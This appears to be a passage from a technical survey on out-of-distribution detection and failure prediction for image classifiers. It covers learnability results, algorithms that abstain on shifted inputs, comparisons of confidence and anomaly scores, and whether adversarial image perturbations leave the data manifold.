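
The attacker may send any inputs, not only slightly altered ones. An attack works if defenders answer many of its inputs wrongly but flag them about as often as natural inputs. A defence works if it answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

A "noticeable" difference in flag rates can be very small. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs, while the defence either keeps errors to 25% or produces flag rates that differ by 0.005 percentage points. The theorem also does not establish which of the two, the attack or the defence, exists for a given task, such as classifying photographs.

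### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

OOD inputs are not defined as small changes to an original photograph, so the theory starts from the training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 results, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether an algorithm trained only on labelled normal inputs can approach the best available detector as its training set grows.

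Let α be the share of OOD inputs among those the system receives. The overall error of a detector h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is its error on normal inputs, including false alarms, and R_out is its error on OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest R_α in its class of detectors. It must do so at a single rate that holds for every α and every permitted pair of normal and OOD distributions.

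If every pair of normal and OOD distributions is permitted, OOD detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Overlap between the distributions is enough to prevent it. Suppose normal inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs are uniform from 1 to 3. Inputs between 1 and 2 could be either, and the best detector accepts them all if 10% of inputs are OOD but rejects them all if 90% are. The normal training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to distinguish the cases. If it accepts a share q of the inputs between 1 and 2, its error exceeds the lowest possible by 0.4(1 − q) in the first case and by 0.4q in the second. At least one of these is 0.2 or more, however much training data it has.

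Measuring AUROC instead removes the dependence on α. But as the likelihood-ratio example showed, the best ranking still depends on where the anomalies lie, which cannot be determined from normal data.

Forbidding overlap between normal and OOD inputs is not enough either. Suppose the detector must accept a single interval, normal inputs occur equally often at 1 and 3, and every OOD input is at 2. An interval that accepts both normal points also accepts 2, so the detector must either miss every OOD input or reject half the normal ones. The better choice again depends on α. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for classes with a finite VC dimension, the condition that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals.

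These results set a high bar, because they compare the algorithm with a detector chosen with knowledge of the OOD distribution. A detector can fail this test and still be useful. Several restrictions make the bar reachable:

- **A finite set of possible inputs.** If normal and OOD inputs never overlap, a large enough fully connected network can learn to separate them exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10-sized images, so it offers little practical reassurance.
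- **A few possible normal distributions.** If the normal data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable when, for each of them, one detector is nearly optimal on the normal data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs.
- **Bounded densities.** The even mixture of normal and OOD inputs must have a density that stays between two fixed positive limits wherever it occurs, so OOD inputs cannot crowd into a tiny gap in the training data. Some detector in the class must also be perfect.
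- **A gap.** Every OOD input must lie more than some fixed distance τ from every possible normal input.

The gap condition justifies the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, provided the input space is bounded and closed. With enough training data, the k-th nearest training point to almost any normal input is closer than τ, while every OOD input is farther than τ from all the training data. This can require a great deal of data, since dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells with a tenth of its side length gives 10 billion cells.

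Far OOD inputs may satisfy the gap condition, but adversarial inputs violate it because they lie next to normal ones. Fang and colleagues leave near OOD detection open and conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to let the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this "non-uniform" version of learnability turns several of the negative results into positive ones, and provides algorithms. An operator who does not know which case applies may still be unable to tell when the training set is large enough.

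### Learning to abstain on arbitrary test inputs

Stronger guarantees are possible if the learner also has the unlabelled inputs it must classify. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make no assumption about how those inputs arise, so they may come from a new camera or an attacker. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs. It uses h to label inputs in S and rejects all others.

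The guarantee limits two quantities: wrong answers on test inputs, and rejections of normal inputs. If P is the training distribution, Q the test distribution and f the correct labelling, these are

err_Q = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S] for x drawn from Q, and

rej_P = Pr[x ∉ S] for x drawn from P.

The rejection rate on Q has no fixed limit, because the system may have to reject every test input if all of them are unfamiliar. That rate can exceed rej_P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

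The unlabelled inputs are essential because a detector fixed in advance will eventually accept some image it should reject, and an attacker who finds that image can send it a thousand times. Even though each copy looks normal on its own, a batch containing a thousand near-identical images looks abnormal.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for test inputs on which the training data leave the answer open:

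1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among classifiers of the same class that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose each classifier labels inputs inside some interval "dog" and the rest "cat". The training data contain dogs between 4 and 6 and cats at 1 and 9, and h uses the interval from 4 to 6. Suppose also that 20% of the test inputs are at 7, which h labels "cat". The interval from 4 to 8 fits the training data just as well but labels them "dog", so with ε = 5% Rejectron rejects them. If only 1% of test inputs were at 7, and h had no other disputed inputs, Rejectron would accept them, since they could add at most 1 percentage point to h's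 error rate.

The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct labelling f belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training data, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would disagree with h on every input that h got wrong, and Rejectron could not stop.

For the bound on rejections, note that Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and h and fewer than 1/ε other classifiers determine S. A set with such a short description that contains all n training inputs will, with high probability, contain nearly all new normal inputs too. For n training and n test inputs, a class of VC dimension d and a failure probability δ, choosing ε to balance the two bounds makes both at most

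ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

This bound holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. The attacker receives n fresh normal inputs and may alter any number of them in any way. Rejectron then makes errors on at most a fraction ε* of the altered batch, and would reject at most ε* of the original inputs. A similar bound, with a larger constant, applies to future inputs from Q.

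### What the guarantee covers and costs

The guarantee counts wrong answers regardless of their cause. An adversarial cat, a badly lit cat and a cat in an odd pose each count as one error if the system accepts the image and labels it "dog". The guarantee applies less well to an airplane, which is neither a cat nor a dog, because the theory assumes that every input has a correct label among the known classes. If every classifier consistent with the training data labels the airplane "dog", Rejectron accepts it.

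The limit applies to the share of wrong answers in the batch, so it does not protect any particular input. With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, ε* is about 2%, which allows about 20,000 wrong answers.

With n = 10,000, ε* is about 17%. A neural network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension of at least about a million, and reducing ε* to 10% for d = 1,000,000 would take nearly 7 billion labelled training inputs and as many unlabelled test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times the data, compared with about ten times when there is no shift and error falls roughly as d/n.

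Rejectron also requires a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. This is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes of classifiers, and ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to find that classifier.

The result is weaker still when even the best classifier in the class makes errors. If all we know is that it errs on at most a fraction η of inputs in both training and testing, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

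A variant called URejectron chooses S without labels. It looks for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It needs a more powerful search and may reject inputs unnecessarily, but it works with a separately trained classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a much simpler version on handwritten letters. They trained one network to classify eight lower-case letters and another to tell training inputs from test inputs, then rejected inputs that the second network clearly identified as test inputs. Half the inputs were upper-case letters in one test and thousands of near-copies of eight letters that a classifier had misclassified in the other. At a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few normal letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% in the upper-case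 test but 76.78% in the near-copy test.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Researchers looking for algorithms that provably run fast have relaxed the requirement to judge each input separately. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the entire test set. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- **Soundness.** If it accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
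- **Completeness.** If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The learner may reject a harmless shift, such as a slightly brighter camera, without breaking either condition.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of input values. It rejects if any moment it checks differs noticeably between the test inputs and the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works if the correct labelling lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on average over the training distribution. The squared difference between two such polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments of degree up to 2k. If enough moments match, polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test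 inputs, so low training error implies low test error.

The number of moments rises steeply with k. An image with 3,072 values has about 3.7 trillion moments of degree up to four. The method also requires a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian, but the test distribution can be anything. For halfspaces, which divide the input space with one flat boundary, a specialised algorithm takes time d^O(log 1/ε) when the training distribution is Gaussian, where d is now the number of input values. For some other classes, including convex sets, any algorithm needs time exponential in d, even though ordinary learning is faster.

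When no classifier fits the labels perfectly, the error bound also depends on

λ = min over f of (training error of f + test error of f).

When λ is large, no single classifier in the class is accurate on both datasets. Unlabelled test inputs are not enough to determine λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order λ.

### Results from 2026

Without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting individual inputs and rejecting a whole test set are equivalent up to a polynomial factor in computation, although the latter looks much easier. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves this by using a learner that rejects whole test sets to build a system that rejects individual inputs. When the learner rejects a test set, it has distinguished that set from the training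 data, which yields a weak rule for guessing which of the two a single input came from. Combining many such rules divides the input space into regions. The system rejects regions that contain almost only test inputs and uses the learner's classifiers where it accepts.

The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, efficient learning of this kind is at least as hard for halfspaces as learning DNF formulas (logical "ors" of "ands"), for which no efficient algorithm has been found in decades of research. Halfspaces can be learned efficiently in this sense if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

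Assumptions about the training distribution also help when rejecting individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) discards test inputs in rounds until the averages of certain polynomials over the remaining inputs are not much larger than over the training data. Each round removes at least a fixed share of the test set, which limits the number of rounds, as in Rejectron. The method places no restriction on the test distribution, but it requires that low-degree polynomials not take extreme values too often under the training distribution.

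Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the bound for imperfect classifiers. Earlier algorithms of this type guaranteed a test error of at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. The new condition for accepting is that every classifier f in the class satisfies

Pr_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ training error of f + ε.

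Checking this requires no test labels. The test error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the test error of f, and therefore at most the sum of f's training error, f's test error and ε. Choosing the f that minimizes the sum of its two errors gives a bound of λ + ε. If that classifier errs on 2% of training inputs and 2% of test inputs, λ is 4%, and the guarantee improves from 6% + ε to 4% + ε.

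Stavropoulos also proves that statistical-query algorithms need time at least d^Ω(1/ε) to meet this condition for halfspaces with imperfect labels under a Gaussian training distribution. These algorithms use only approximate averages over the data, and they include many standard methods, such as gradient descent.

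## Do detectors catch natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong?

Detectors catch some natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but the classifier's confidence usually catches more. On CIFAR-100, one classifier's highest softmax probability ranked a wrong answer below a right one 85% of the time, while four scores designed for OOD detection did so 69% to 78% of the time. Anomaly scores tend to be higher on hard natural inputs than on easy ones, so a detector meant for unfamiliar inputs will also flag some familiar but hard ones. Which ones it flags depends largely on why they are hard.

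### Why a natural input can be hard

A photograph may show a cat and a dog together on a sofa. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a classifier that predicts "dog" may be wrong only because the label is "cat". Photographs like this also occur in the training data, so there is no particular reason to expect a density model to score them as unusual. They can look anomalous under scores computed from the classifier's raw class scores, because two classes both fit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, and tested whether such scores could distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD images. The AUROC was only about 0.6, which means that if one image is drawn from each set, the ImageNet photograph gets the more anomalous score about four times in ten. These scores measure uncertainty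 about which label applies, and a second known object can cause as much uncertainty as an unknown one.

A rare view of a known class, such as a cat photographed from below through a glass table, should look more anomalous because few training images resemble it. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which introduced the Deep k-NN detector, offers a test of this. At every layer of the classifier, the method finds the 75 training images with the most similar features. For each possible label j it then counts

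α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

It compares this count with the counts for held-out images and their true labels to get a p-value. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Normal inputs should have an average credibility of about 50% or more, because the p-values of their true labels average about 50%. Handwritten digits rotated by 45° averaged 9%, and rotated house numbers averaged 18%. Rotation is an artificial stand-in for a rare view, but the result supports the expectation. However, inputs from unknown classes scored about the same. Letters averaged 6% on the digit classifier, and CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 15% on the house-number classifier. An operator therefore cannot tell from a credibility of 8% whether the input is a rotated digit or a letter.

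Being rare within a class seems to be a fairly stable property of an image. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) scored images from four datasets with five independent measures of how well represented each image is in the data. The five measures were highly correlated, and together they could identify uncommon varieties within a class. This suggests that a detector can respond to real differences between rare and common images. But a classifier can still label a rare image correctly, so flagging rare images is not the same as flagging errors.

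Misleading backgrounds are harder to detect. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* describes an ImageNet classifier that labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball". The ten most similar training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air as in the photograph. Cropping out the ball changed the label to "racket", and the most similar images then showed tennis players on grass. If the surroundings give an image the ordinary features of the wrong class, a detector that uses those features has little basis for flagging it.

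Some apparent errors are mistakes in the dataset. If a clear handwritten 4 is labelled "9" and the classifier predicts 4, the prediction is correct and a good detector should not flag the image. The same researchers searched two test sets for images where Deep k-NN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. All the examples they show were mislabelled or ambiguous. High credibility helped find bad labels here, but a benchmark that uses those labels would count each such image as an error the detector missed.

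### Photographs chosen because they fool a classifier

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built two sets of unaltered photographs by keeping ones that a classifier got wrong. ImageNet-A contains hard natural inputs from the known classes, and ImageNet-O contains OOD inputs, which show objects outside those classes.

The researchers built ImageNet-A in four steps:

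1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier should not confuse with one another, and downloaded photographs of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if any crop received the correct label, or if either classifier gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They limited each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 photographs.
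4. They selected clear photographs of a single class by hand.

The classifiers' filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, classified about 2% of the set correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

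ImageNet-O contains 2,000 hand-picked photographs from a larger version of ImageNet. All come from outside the 1,000 known classes, yet a ResNet-50 labelled them with high confidence. One example is a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles the known class "triceratops". Guessing would detect these images with an average precision of 16.7%. With the highest softmax probability as the score, ResNet-50 reached 16.2% and DenseNet-121 reached 16.1%.

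Classifiers soon improved on these results, which are now mainly of historical interest. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached 6.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A and an average precision of 18.0% on ImageNet-O. DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, reached 28.2% and 24.8% on the same two measures. By 2021, a system that combined an object detector with the classifier EfficientNet-B7 labelled 54% of ImageNet-A correctly.

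Li, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced that system in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They suspected that backgrounds explained many of the errors, and mapped which regions of 100 ImageNet-A photographs had most influenced a classifier's answer. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, those regions did not overlap the object. One classifier labelled a stingray "volcano" with 88% probability, mainly because of its surroundings. Locating the object before classifying it raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 network from 7.4% to 22.3%, with images of the same size. Classifiers still did much worse than people after the researchers cropped the objects by hand, so background was only part of the difficulty.

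The selection procedure limits what the two sets can show. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of exactly 0.00% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, which is what the filter would produce. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%. The failures of quite different networks on these images are more informative. The sets do not show how often such images occur in use, since only about one dragonfly photograph in a thousand ended up in ImageNet-A.

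ImageNet-O also puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage, because the dataset was built from images that this score had failed to flag. A different anomaly score could therefore beat confidence on this set without being better in general.

ImageNet-A's photographs also come from different websites than ImageNet's. ImageNet-A is about 50 from ImageNet's validation set on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet's own validation and test sets are about 1 apart. A detector could therefore flag ImageNet-A for its photographic style, without responding to whatever makes the classifier fail. An ordinary test set avoids this problem because the images the classifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong come from the same source.

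### Predicting errors from confidence

Failure prediction means ranking a classifier's answers so that wrong ones can be separated from right ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the standard baseline, which ranks answers by the highest softmax probability. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random error has lower confidence than a random correct answer. Average precision is calculated with errors as the inputs to detect, and the figure in brackets is the result of guessing.

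| Data | Share of answers that are wrong | AUROC | Average precision (guessing) | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 48% (1.7%) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 43% (5%) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 62% (21%) | 66% |

The classifiers were badly overconfident, averaging 80% confidence on the CIFAR-10 images they got wrong. But they were usually even more confident when they were right, so an operator can still find likely errors by flagging the least confident answers, even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

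On CIFAR-10, the average precision was below one half, so fewer than half of the flagged answers were errors, averaged over detection rates. The classifier therefore labels many hard images correctly but with low confidence, and flagging these images sends correct answers to a person for checking.

### An unfamiliar input and a wrong answer are different events

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss the classifier's errors on normal data. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by flagging images according to their true source. They paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers with various OOD sets and ran two classifiers on each pair. When the OOD images came from new classes, the classifiers got all of them wrong, and the simulated detector caught all of those errors. But in the median test it still missed more than 7% of all errors, because those errors were on normal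 images.

This percentage depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If a test contains m images from new classes and n normal ones, and the classifier mislabels a share e of the normal ones, a perfect OOD detector catches a share

m / (m + en)

of all errors. With equal numbers and a 5% error rate, this is about 95%. In the earlier example of a million inputs, there were 1,000 anomalies and 19,980 errors on normal inputs. If the classifier is wrong on every anomaly, a perfect OOD detector would catch only 4.8% of all the wrong answers. Benchmarks with many OOD images make this gap look small.

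Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain the difference through the best possible rule for each task. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting an input costs c. Answering has an expected cost of 1 minus the probability that the top label is correct, so the system should reject x when

max P(label | x) < 1 − c.

This is known as Chow's rule. The best rule for OOD detection is a threshold on the density ratio, as explained earlier. If π is the share of normal inputs, the system should reject x when

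p(x | normal) / p(x | anomaly) < (1 − π) / π.

Chow's rule flags inputs where the known classes overlap, while the density rule flags inputs that are more typical of anomalies than of normal data.

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose cats follow N(−2,1) and dogs follow N(2,1), the two are equally common, and the classifier answers "dog" above 0 and "cat" below. It is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, and most of those lie close to 0. Three scores, each set to flag 5% of normal inputs, give very different results:

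| Score | Inputs it flags | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Between −0.43 and 0.43 | 66% |
| Distance to nearest class mean | Between −0.16 and 0.16, and beyond ±3.84 | 32% |
| Density of all normal data | Beyond ±3.64 | Almost none |

The density score never flags images midway between cats and dogs, because both classes contribute to the density there and keep it just above the threshold. The images it does flag are extreme but easy to classify, such as an unusually doglike dog. If the classes were closer together, at −1 and 1, the density would be highest at 0, where the classifier can only guess.

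An unfamiliar object at x = 6 gives the opposite result. The classifier labels it a dog with almost 100% probability, so the confidence score accepts it, but the other two scores flag it. Confidence can still detect OOD inputs that fall between the known classes, which helps explain why it is a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

### Anomaly scores against plain confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested whether OOD scores also predict when real classifiers fail. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and ODIN rescales the classifier's raw scores and slightly changes the input.

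| Classifier and data | Softmax confidence | Largest raw score | Energy | ReAct | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.747 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.690 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.810 |
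| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.681 | 0.757 |

Softmax confidence did best in every row, and the same pattern held on ImageNet. Training a network for OOD detection did not help either. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence for all three networks, for example from 0.849 to 0.838 on ResNet-110. Zhu and colleagues argue that learning to separate normal data from outliers shrinks the differences in confidence among normal images, and failure prediction relies on those differences.

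None of these scores measures distances between features. Jaeger and colleagues evaluate one that does, Mahalanobis distance, on a vision transformer. They use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The system first accepts only its most trusted answers, then gradually accepts more, and AURC is the average error rate among the accepted answers over that process.

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, two of them wrong. If the score ranks the two errors last, the running error rate is 0 for the first eight answers, then 1/9 and finally 2/10, so the average (the AURC) is 0.03. If the score ranks the two errors first, the average is 0.49. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC, so the measure depends on both how few errors the classifier makes and how well the score detects them.

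AURC in the table is multiplied by 1,000, so it gives the average number of errors per 1,000 accepted answers. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into broad groups, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Normal data | What the test adds | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nothing | 14.2 | 21.4 |
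| BREEDS | Nothing | 1.89 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS | Unseen varieties of known groups | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise, blur and other corruption | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | Held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| iWildCam | Held-out animals | 267 | 360 |

Softmax confidence had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance on all six ordinary test sets and all six tests with covariate shift. Mahalanobis distance was better in at least seven of the eleven tests with new classes. AURC also reflects accuracy, so differences between the trained classifiers may account for part of some gaps. But the overall pattern matches the one-dimensional example.

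Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical error that can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round to exactly 1 when the top raw score is more than about 17 above the others, so all such answers tie. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 and lowered the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95. Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, so it would have appeared to beat confidence at 32-bit precision. Some earlier comparisons on very confident classifiers may therefore have unfairly favoured other scores.

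*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* reached similar results. It compared detectors on 45 classifiers and 8 test datasets, and treated any input the classifier got wrong as one the detector should reject. Softmax confidence did about as well as newer detectors or better. Some detectors were best on one classifier and almost useless on another, so an operator cannot assume that a published ranking will apply to a different network.

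Direct evidence on whether density models of pixels predict classifier errors is more limited. The closest method in these experiments is the energy score, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as an implicit density estimate. It did worse than confidence throughout.

### Misclassified inputs look more like OOD inputs

Anomaly scores partly reflect how hard an image is to classify. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, split the normal CIFAR-10 test images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, then measured how well four detectors separated each group from OOD images. All four separated the misclassified images less well. FPR@95 ranged from 11% to 37% for correctly classified images and from 39% to 85% for misclassified ones, more than doubling for every detector.

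The misclassified images generally looked less anomalous than the OOD images, but the overlap was large. Thresholds that accepted 95% of the misclassified images accepted less than 95% of the OOD images, which is the rate expected if a detector could not distinguish the two groups. A threshold low enough to catch most OOD inputs will therefore also flag a disproportionate number of the classifier's errors.

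LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, deliberately uses this overlap. It adds a small layer that learns to reduce the classifier's confidence on training images the classifier gets wrong, and then treats OOD images as similar errors. It needs enough errors to learn from, so it can fail as the classifier improves. On MNIST, with textures as the OOD images, the AUROC was 0.955 when the classifier was right on 88% of its training images. After five more passes through the data, training accuracy had reached 98% and the AUROC had fallen to 0.079, which means the detector usually ranked textures as more normal than digits. This result comes from a single pair of datasets.

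The features of misclassified images can also be unusual for their class. Guérin and colleagues mapped the CIFAR-10 training features in two dimensions and found that misclassified images often lay well outside the compact cluster of their labelled class. They tested a detector called Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box that contains the features of a class and flags inputs outside it, so a few stray images can make the box much too large. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 training images. Removing misclassified training images before fitting raised the average share of errors the detector caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed at about 68%.

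This does not show that misclassified images are rare in the data as a whole. A cat image can be far from other cat images and close to many dog images, and a detector that ignores class labels would then score it as normal.

### Is a flag on a hard input a false alarm?

Counting misclassified images as normal can change which detector appears better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* compared softmax confidence with GradNorm, which uses the gradients of the classifier's loss, on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The FPR@95 of softmax confidence was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as normal, but 16.6% better when only correctly classified images did.

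Part of the reason is that a ResNet-50 typically mislabels about 24% of ImageNet's validation images. If the detector must accept 95% of all validation images, it can reject at most 5 of every 24 errors, or 21%. Softmax confidence is low on many of these errors, so the threshold has to be low enough to accept most of them, and it then accepts many OOD images too. Softmax confidence therefore scores worse on the conventional test because it is good at predicting the classifier's errors.

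Guérin and colleagues argue that flagging a misclassified cat image is a success for an operator who wants to stop wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues add that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes, so errors on those classes will be the most common.

The case for calling it a false alarm is that an operator may use flags to discover new classes, spot a faulty camera or look for tampering, and a cat in an odd pose is evidence of none of these. In the example of a million inputs, suppose a detector catches all 1,000 anomalies but also flags half of the 19,980 errors on normal images. Even if it never flags a correct answer, only 9% of its flags are anomalies, so someone looking for attackers would spend nearly all their time on ordinary photographs.

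The right response also depends on the cause of the error. An operator may need to add a class for an unfamiliar object or retrain the classifier on more examples of rare views of cats. A photograph of both a cat and a dog may need two labels, and a mislabelled test image needs only its label corrected. An operator cannot tell from a single anomaly score which of these applies.

Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different tests. Jaeger and colleagues recommend judging failure detection on all of the classifier's errors, but excluding misclassified normal images from tests of how well a detector recognizes new classes. Whether the detector accepts or flags those images then has no effect on its score. Reporting results separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect answers, as LeVine and colleagues did, preserves more information because it shows an operator how many flags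 of each kind to expect. The two-score system described earlier also separates these cases when it is in use.

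## Are adversarial and hard natural inputs unusual in the same way?

Adversarial and hard natural inputs are often unusual in different ways. An ordinary attack adds faint pixel patterns that no camera produces, whereas a real photograph of a cat in an odd pose does not contain them. The difference shrinks when an attacker makes only the smallest change that works, or uses an image generator to produce a natural-looking picture.

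### The region where natural images lie

An image with random pixel values almost always looks like static. Natural images fill only a thin region of pixel space that researchers call the data manifold. Like a flat sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room, the manifold has fewer dimensions than the space around it. Changing a cat's pose or the lighting produces another plausible photograph, but most other changes to the pixels do not.

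Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, out of 3,072. Their lower estimate is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. This gives little weight to directions in which images vary only slightly. The higher estimate uses distances between neighbouring images and comes out too low unless the sample is enormous. The true number may therefore be larger, though probably still far below 3,072.

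A widely held view is that ordinary adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, while a classifier's errors on the manifold are failures to generalise from the training data. PixelDefend relied on this view. If the view is right, a detector could catch ordinary attacks by measuring how far an input lies from the manifold, but fixing the errors on the manifold would require a better classifier.

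Geometry makes it plausible that adversarial changes move an image off the data manifold. If the manifold has 20 dimensions around a photograph in a 3,072-dimensional pixel space, a random direction has on average 20/3,072, or about 0.7%, of its squared length along the manifold. An attack follows the classifier's gradient, which is not random, but nearly all of the change still points off the manifold unless the gradient happens to line up with it.

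An image can also lie on the manifold but still be rare. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 unaltered photographs on which a network that locates and labels objects made confident errors. The photographs tended to fall in parts of feature space where the training set had few images. For example, the training set had few underwater scenes because it had no fish class. A density-based detector might flag such photographs. But the collection includes objects from unknown classes, such as a shark labelled "airplane", so it does not show that hard natural inputs from known classes are usually rare.

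### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

To test this directly, researchers need a dataset whose manifold they know. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built one by having a program draw the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shift, shear, scale and rotate them. They attacked a classifier trained on these images. For each image the attack altered, they searched for the closest image the program could draw with the same letter and font.

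The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the attacker's change. This means the attack had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

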